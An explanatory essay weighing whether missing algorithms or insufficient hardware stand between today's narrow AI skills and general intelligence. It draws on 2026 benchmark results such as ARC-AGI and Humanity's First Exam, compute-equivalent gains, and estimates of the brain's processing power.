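# Narrow AI skills and general intelligence: are algorithms or hardware the main barrier?

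## What it means to say that algorithms, not hardware, are the barrier

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the hardware that does the calculating, the algorithms that determine what it calculates, and the data from which a system learns. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics but still fail at jobs that people learn fairly easily. Some researchers take this contrast as evidence that general intelligence requires better algorithms rather than bigger computers. Others expect larger versions of present systems to achieve it. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because "algorithms are the barrier" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

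### Narrow skill and general intelligence

A narrow skill is competence at one kind of task that does not carry over to unfamiliar kinds. For example, software that predicts the shapes of proteins cannot draft contracts. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across the range of tasks people can handle, including new ones.

The part about new tasks dates back to the early use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. In that book, AGI meant, among other things, a system that could learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

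François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old. It treats skill as only the output of this process. Suppose a program needs a hundred million games to reach a certain strength at chess and a person needs five thousand. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the person is more intelligent, unless the person started with far more relevant knowledge. A closely related term is sample efficiency, which refers to how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given performance.

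*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether a large enough collection of narrow skills would amount to general intelligence. If general intelligence is defined by a list of tasks, a large collection of narrow skills can come close to meeting the definition. If it is defined as the ability to learn, a system with broad enough training can appear to be learning when it is drawing on what it already has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to dividing systems into just narrow and general, and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

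*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more radically that human thought is not general in any meaningful way, so definitions modelled on people fail from the start. The objection seems right about the word "general" but seems to do little to weaken the comparison with people. Even if people are specialists of a kind, we can still ask whether a machine can learn what they can learn.

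The strongest systems fall short by that measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls OpenAI's GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot do the work of Patel's video editor. Patel adds that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, so narrowness is a matter of degree.

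### Compute, training and loss

Compute is the amount of calculation done. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 3,200 years for such a run, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

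The models in question are neural networks: very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss is the measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each piece of text, one takes the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability; the loss is the average. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. (Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.)

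After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most models then stop learning. Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment, with lasting changes and without losing earlier skills. A common complaint is that models lack this ability. Patel observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people do not rehearse every piece of software in a special training phase before they start a job.

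"Algorithm" has a broad meaning in this debate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the way developers divide a budget between a larger model and more text. Algorithmic progress means using better methods to get better performance from the same training compute. Better data can have the same effect, and a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI groups the two as "software progress".

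### Three readings of the claim

1. The missing-method reading: enough hardware already exists, and only the method is missing.
2. The ceiling reading: current methods would not reach general intelligence at any affordable scale.
3. The margin reading: at present, an extra unit of research insight buys more than an extra unit of compute.

The forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* combines the missing-method and ceiling readings. It predicts that today's networks will not match the brain in every domain, however far anyone scales them (robotics is an exception, because hardware is the limit there). On this view, the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm that could be described in a handful of scientific papers. The post withholds the technical reasoning, so it is more a prediction than an argument that others can check. A commenter noted that Steven Byrnes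 had called the same situation a "hardware overhang", which is the clearer term for a situation in which existing hardware could run a far more capable system if somebody knew the right algorithm. Training that system would be harder than running it, and might take more compute than anyone has.

It is possible to accept the missing-method reading and reject the ceiling. An engineer might believe that a brain-like method would work on existing data centres, and also that present methods would achieve the same result with ten thousand times more compute. On this view, the missing method would reduce the compute needed but would not be the only way to get there.

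*The future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives one reason to believe in a ceiling: a deep learning model is a big curve fitted to a large amount of data, and it struggles with anything the data did not prepare it for. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six gaps that scaling will not close, including continual learning and data efficiency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a milder position and has said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026) quotes him alongside other heads of AI companies. Among them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sound as if they expect the current approach to be enough.

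Whether current methods have a ceiling depends largely on which methods count as "current". Around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some people felt that something more was necessary. Since then, developers have added reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the use of outside tools. People who believe in the ceiling can count these additions as the missing ideas, while people who believe in scale can count them as a continuation of the old methods. No result will settle the dispute unless both sides agree beforehand on what the current methods include. What counts as "affordable" also changes as budgets grow.

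Someone can also accept the ceiling reading and reject the missing-method one. A neuroscientist, for example, might think the field lacks both the algorithm and the hardware, because they expect today's networks to level off and think that doing what neurons do takes more calculation than any existing machine can deliver.

The margin reading is a claim about the next step in progress, not about where progress will end. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, holds a view close to it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with research leading again from 2026. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doubts that it would transform everything. His reason is that models "generalize dramatically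 worse than people", in the words of the Dwarkesh Podcast's subtitle for the interview.

The margin reading does not require a ceiling. A research director who is sure that present methods would reach general intelligence at 10^30 FLOP may still hire researchers before buying chips, because a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten costs less than ten times the chips. Conversely, a colleague convinced of the ceiling might still spend the next dollar on chips, reasoning that only large experiments show which new ideas work.

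### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers compare the contributions of algorithms and hardware by measuring both in terms of training compute. Suppose an old method needs 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a certain score on a test, and a new method needs 10^23. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the new method cuts the requirement, here 10. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this gain. If the developer also triples training compute, from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, effective compute rises to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 times the original amount. The new model should then do about as well as the old method would have done with that much compute.

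Because the two factors multiply, studies usually divide the credit between them using logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of 30 is 1.48. The new method contributes 1 and the larger budget 0.48, so the method gets about two thirds of the credit. On the margin reading, we also need to know which was the better buy, which means comparing the cost of the research, including the compute used in experiments, with the cost of the extra chips.

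Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, defined effective compute as the amount of calculation it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 until they matched the models of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". To estimate the gain from an improvement, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, look for a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger one without it. If the larger model used five times the training compute, the improvement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

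Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f(C), so the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Because f depends on C, the gain can change with scale. The example above relies on the unstated assumption that the factor of 10 still holds at the larger budget.

The measure breaks down when a new method reaches a score that the old method cannot reach with any amount of compute. Suppose the old method's score approaches 60 percent but never passes it. It scores 50 with 10^22 FLOP, and every further 10,000-fold increase in compute cuts the shortfall to a tenth, so it scores 59 with 10^26 FLOP and 59.9 with 10^30. A new method scores 61 with 10^23 FLOP. At a score of 59.9 the gain is at least ten million-fold, but at 61 there is no gain to calculate, because the old method never reaches that score. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge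 case in which the function is undefined, or informally requires "infinite" compute.

The edge case is central to the ceiling reading. If current methods can never reach general intelligence, their curve must flatten somewhere beyond the range anyone has measured. Measured gains come from levels that both methods reached, or from extending the old curve on the assumption that it keeps its shape. A gain of 10 or 10,000 on past tests is therefore equally consistent with a ceiling just ahead and with no ceiling. In the weaker version of the reading, current methods could reach general intelligence, but only with more compute than anyone could afford. This corresponds to the 59.9 mark, where a gain exists but is enormous and no one can check it by experiment.

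Hernandez and Brown ran into the same difficulty when estimating how much compute older methods would need to match newer ones. They guessed that DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed at least a thousand times more compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go. If the comparison goes back as far as brute-force search, it yields "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". They advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases. They also conclude that the first appearance of a capability probably accounts for more algorithmic progress than the later reductions in compute that people can measure, so measured gains may understate what ideas have contributed.

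*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the usual method but also makes the reverse comparison, measuring how much more a fixed amount of compute achieves each year. This would register the step from 60 to 61, but in points on a scale rather than in compute. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. It can reproduce an existing level of performance with very little compute, so it shows up as a large gain. But, as the Epoch AI post explains, if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distilling it does not increase what the next 10^25 FLOP can achieve.

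### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Compute grows steadily enough for people to extrapolate it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes a little under five years. If current methods needed a thousand times today's compute, a forecaster could put a rough date on general intelligence, provided there was enough money and electricity. The same calculation can't predict when someone will find a missing idea. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues people could have invented it two years earlier. Few people in 2015 could have said whether it was two years away or ten. If a missing method is the barrier,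 its discovery could also take effect quickly, since the machines to run it would already exist.

Even steady algorithmic progress changes forecasts a great deal. Ajeya Cotra's model of when AGI might arrive originally had a median of around 2050. According to the Epoch AI post, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra had underestimated progress in software. The post's own estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over three years, that range compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold. Forecasts are correspondingly far apart. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

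## What today's AI does well and what it still does badly

People who argue that AI is missing an algorithm usually start by contrasting its successes in mathematics with its failures at everyday tasks. Measurements from 2026 show more precisely where it succeeds and fails.

### Mathematics and software

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions this result alongside the model's poor scores on simple puzzle games. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists other recent advances, including AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann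 hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers track this with a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that a model completes half the time. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-January prediction about software time horizons already looked too cautious by early March.

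In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so developers can generate practice problems and mark the answers automatically. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate work wherever such exact feedback exists and the underlying model already knows enough about the subject.

### Easy questions and hard pictures

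For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the logic. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three people answered its original correctly.

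The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a family four times. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 percent, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.

On the second measure, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 100 percent to 33. The researchers collected six answers to each question, and if five of the six are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is 5/15, or one third.

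People averaged 91 percent on a single try at the originals, so the leading models were at least as accurate as a typical tester. The 86 percent can't be compared with human performance, because nobody asked people to answer each family 16 times. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model from a panel had answered incorrectly in spring and summer 2026. The exam is therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often they make them.

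Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The two most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its 16-answer score rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbol-handling questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision questions.

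Random lapses account for only about half of the shortfall. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9 percent of questions at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent on all four, so nearly all its failures were on a few questions that it practically never got right. Models usually solved other variants of the questions they failed. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three drew 11 in total. The models came from three companies. A shared fault in how they read certain pictures seems a better explanation than an inability to reason about space.

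### Robots

General-purpose language models have become better at controlling robots, but their results depend heavily on how much of the control problem engineers have already solved. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, and that even the leading models could not control a humanoid without a previously trained controller. Models that supervise such a controller can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks.

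Speed is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the long delay between commands to slow reasoning and to internet connections, but predicts that developers will overcome it.

Purpose-trained robots have advanced faster than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. But engineers trained a model on recordings of a person remotely operating the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the robot could then do it. A robot trained this way to spread peanut butter still needs new demonstrations before it can turn a key.

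### The lesson of chess and Go

People once expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the best human chess players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. Each system could play only the one game it was built for.

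OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, took this approach further. It trained on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play, using a small selection of the game's characters. Chollet points out that within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's definition of intelligence explains why such victories reveal so little. If priors are the relevant knowledge built in at the start, and generalisation difficulty is how much a task demands beyond the system's preparation, then in simplified form each task contributes

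generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence, and the total is an average over many tasks. Developers can buy almost any level of skill by increasing the priors, as with Deep Blue, or the experience, as with OpenAI Five. Either makes the denominator larger, so the skill improves while the measured intelligence can stay low.

The method behind AlphaGo carried over to other games. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same learning procedure to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. But each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so learning one gave no head start on the next. The question about language models is whether they resemble a single AlphaZero network, which is narrow, or the learning procedure, which is more general but needs a new round of training for each skill.

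### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test meant to expose systems that depend on memory or on huge numbers of examples. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

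The test remained hard for AI for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 percent using test-time training, which briefly retrains the network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Language models with only pretraining did badly at any size, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was still true in March 2026. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models.

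ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It still used grids, but test-takers had to reason in several steps, applying rules in sequence and inferring what symbols meant. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent sixteen months after the test's release.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The designers wanted to test whether a system could gather information for itself. Of the ten people who tried each game, at least two fully solved it the first time they saw it.

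The scoring rewards models for using fewer actions. A level's score is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared. If a typical person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 percent; if it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count more.

At release no leading model reached 1 percent. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put those two newer models at 0.43 and 0.18 percent. One common failure in their replays was to work out correctly what a single action did and then form a false picture of the whole game. The scores then rose within months, as this selection from ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

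| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
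| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Part of the rise came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and relays its moves. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and by compressing long histories. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning. Some of the apparent inability to learn new games came from models not retaining their last few moves, which the developers fixed without changing the network.

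Astra also needed less experience of each game than people do. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. But the run with the highest score cost almost $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas people earned about $13 per game attempted.

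In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether a correct answer on an ARC puzzle means a model has learned the puzzle's rule. They took puzzles from ARC-AGI-1's public training set and asked five models to use each rule in five ways: write it as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 percent.

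Some of the drop is expected because a model had to pass five tests instead of one, and the new puzzles were also harder in the ordinary format. The models' contradictions are more telling. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another of the tests wrong, Beger and colleagues found that the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21 percent of the time, so the model was usually not following the rule it had just stated. These were models from early 2026, mostly running at low reasoning effort, and three of them scored 0.5 percent or less on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The results are more useful for judging what high scores on the first version meant than for judging the models of late 2026.

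### Does an uneven profile imply a missing algorithm?

The argument that AI's uneven skills point to a missing algorithm assumes that a system with the right algorithm would find the same things easy and hard as people do, and it is not obvious why it would. In the pool of questions from which Kelly and colleagues built their exam, people were least accurate on mathematics and symbol handling (76 percent) and most accurate on vision (84 percent), while the models showed the reverse order. Judged against a language model's abilities, human abilities would look uneven too. The general pattern that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines has long been known as Moravec's paradox.

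The unevenness also has more ordinary explanations. The internet contains a great deal of mathematics but few captions that say exactly how many keys are on a ring, and developers put the most effort into areas where a computer can mark the answers. A network might have a good learning algorithm and still count badly because nobody has trained it to count things in pictures. Current strengths and weaknesses are not enough to distinguish a lack of training from a missing algorithm, so how the weaknesses disappear is better evidence.

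Those who doubt that anything is missing reply that more scale, data and reinforcement learning closed earlier gaps. The pace of recent progress supports their view. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. Vision is also improving quickly. On the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, the 16-answer score rose from 74 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 90 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came two and a half months later. Chollet, who designed the ARC tests to measure what machines lacked, said progress had been twice as fast as expected and brought forward a forecast of AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

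The history of ARC-AGI-1 only partly supports this reply, because scaling up pretraining did not solve the benchmark. In 2022, language models still lacked an important idea, which was to train them to reason at length before answering. That idea arrived within about two years and worked on the same kind of network. This suggests that algorithms matter, but not that the missing ones must be radically different from what exists.

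Sceptics reply that developers closed the gaps by training on each one in turn, as engineers did with chess, Go and peanut butter. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the first two versions of ARC. A developer has a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful reasoning, and repeats this until the model has covered millions of puzzles. The private test puzzles then contain little that is new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

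The table further supports this. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 percent in October. If the models' scores on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles reflected a general ability to learn new rules, they would probably have scored higher on ARC-AGI-3's games. However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, so the comparison is imperfect.

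It is harder to say whether the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones to prevent it, and the changes that tripled Sol's score had nothing to do with any particular game. But ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI trained Astra on games of this kind. A Hacker News discussion quotes Chollet as writing in February that if big laboratories targeted the benchmark, "numbers will go up fast". Targeted training would produce a large jump on one kind of test and none on another, and Pixel Magazine reports that Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points, on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of knowledge, coding and reading. However, Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks put Astra first.

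Whether Astra learns new games more efficiently than people depends partly on its earlier training. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts the actions a player takes in the game but not that training. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, that practice would count in the denominator of Chollet's formula, and Astra would look less efficient. If it had not, the result is the best evidence so far that present methods can produce a general ability to learn.

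In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be checked. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI either, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus also sees the result as vindication, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic models of the world, and Astra wrote itself a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI achieved this. If it emerged from ordinary training, then the existing approach can produce at least one of the methods that critics thought somebody would have to design.

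If the rejoinder is entirely right, present methods carry skills over to new kinds of task less well than human learning does, so developers need fresh data and training for each new skill. That would not prove that there is a limit to what these methods can learn. Whether developers can keep adding skills this way depends on the tasks. A computer can produce a million variations of a puzzle and mark them all. The work of Patel's video editor is much harder to turn into such exercises, because it involves taste, a particular client and a standard that changes from one project to the next.

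The most informative scores are therefore those from the first weeks of a new kind of test, before developers have had time to prepare. In March 2026 the best such score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 percent, although better memory settings might have raised it. ARC Prize has not yet given the models of late 2026 a similarly unfamiliar test, and is still working out what its next one should measure.

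## Whether computers already match the brain's processing power

Another argument for a missing algorithm is based on hardware rather than test scores. It compares an estimate of how much calculation the human brain does each second with the speed of existing machines. If the machines are already as fast as a brain but still cannot do what a person does, they must lack the right algorithm.

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with limited resources. But neurons do not add and multiply floating-point numbers, so researchers have to estimate how many FLOP would do the same job, and their estimates differ enormously.

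### The retina and the thousand-dollar brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's processing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

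Moravec conceded that this probably isn't enough to simulate real neurons, since it allows each one only 1,000 instructions per second. The estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. It was a hundred times Moravec's 1970s figure of 10^12. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution*, even that earlier figure had seemed "horribly pessimistic", because AI researchers' computers then managed about 10^6.

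In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing speed in the 2020s. His prediction was about right, since a chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP per second, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Robots with human abilities did not arrive at the same time, so either hardware was not the missing part or Moravec's figure for the brain was too low.

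The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. "So now the controversy is focused on the algorithms," Kurzweil said in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). His price forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about 1,000. At the 2020 price above, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP per second.

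Kurzweil hoped to get the algorithms by reverse-engineering the brain, and thought effective models of most of it were two decades away. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard this is. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm by 2020 that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason, because the worm has so few neurons.

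### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the computing speed needed to match the human brain. A shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), sets out the arithmetic.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the method that counts signals between cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Each neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second in total. One FLOP is enough for a simple model of how each of these spikes affects the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

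This leaves out learning and the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells. Carlsmith guesses that they don't add much, because most of them are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, but the guess is less certain for learning.

A second approach, like Moravec's, scales up from one part of the brain. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, and scaling those up to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20. Scaling up from image-recognition networks, with some admittedly "very made-up" assumptions about how much of the brain does similar work, gives a middle estimate of 10^15 to 10^16.

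The third approach uses physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. The brain's work could require more than this, because the brain might compute in ways that erase fewer bits, but Carlsmith doubts that the requirement is higher.

The last approach compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* describes this as a useful and fairly independent check on estimates that count calculations. Carlsmith cites the group's result, which converts to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, but did not check it.

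Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, so a cleverer design might need far less. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may favour low figures.

Published estimates of the brain's processing power range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Some of the highest, including Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, are for emulation, which means copying a brain's workings at a chosen level of detail. A system that only has to do what people can do could leave out most of that detail.

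### Thirty years of thinking, in FLOP

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would do about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. That total covers everything the person learned and did.

Nvidia's B200, a current AI chip, does 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The newer B300 does 1.35 × 10^16. Some calculations need higher precision, though. As a rough rule, doubling the precision halves the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the B200 would do about 2.25 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers, which is still twice Carlsmith's central figure. At full speed, one B200 would take about three and a half years to do the 10^24 FLOP with 4-bit numbers, or about 14 years with 16-bit numbers.

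The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some models released in 2026 probably used more compute, but their developers have not published figures. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a similar guess for Mythos, about 10^27 FLOP.

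How these machines compare with a person depends on which brain estimate one uses:

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Brains matched by one B200 at 4 bits | 30-year lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 900 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 9 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |

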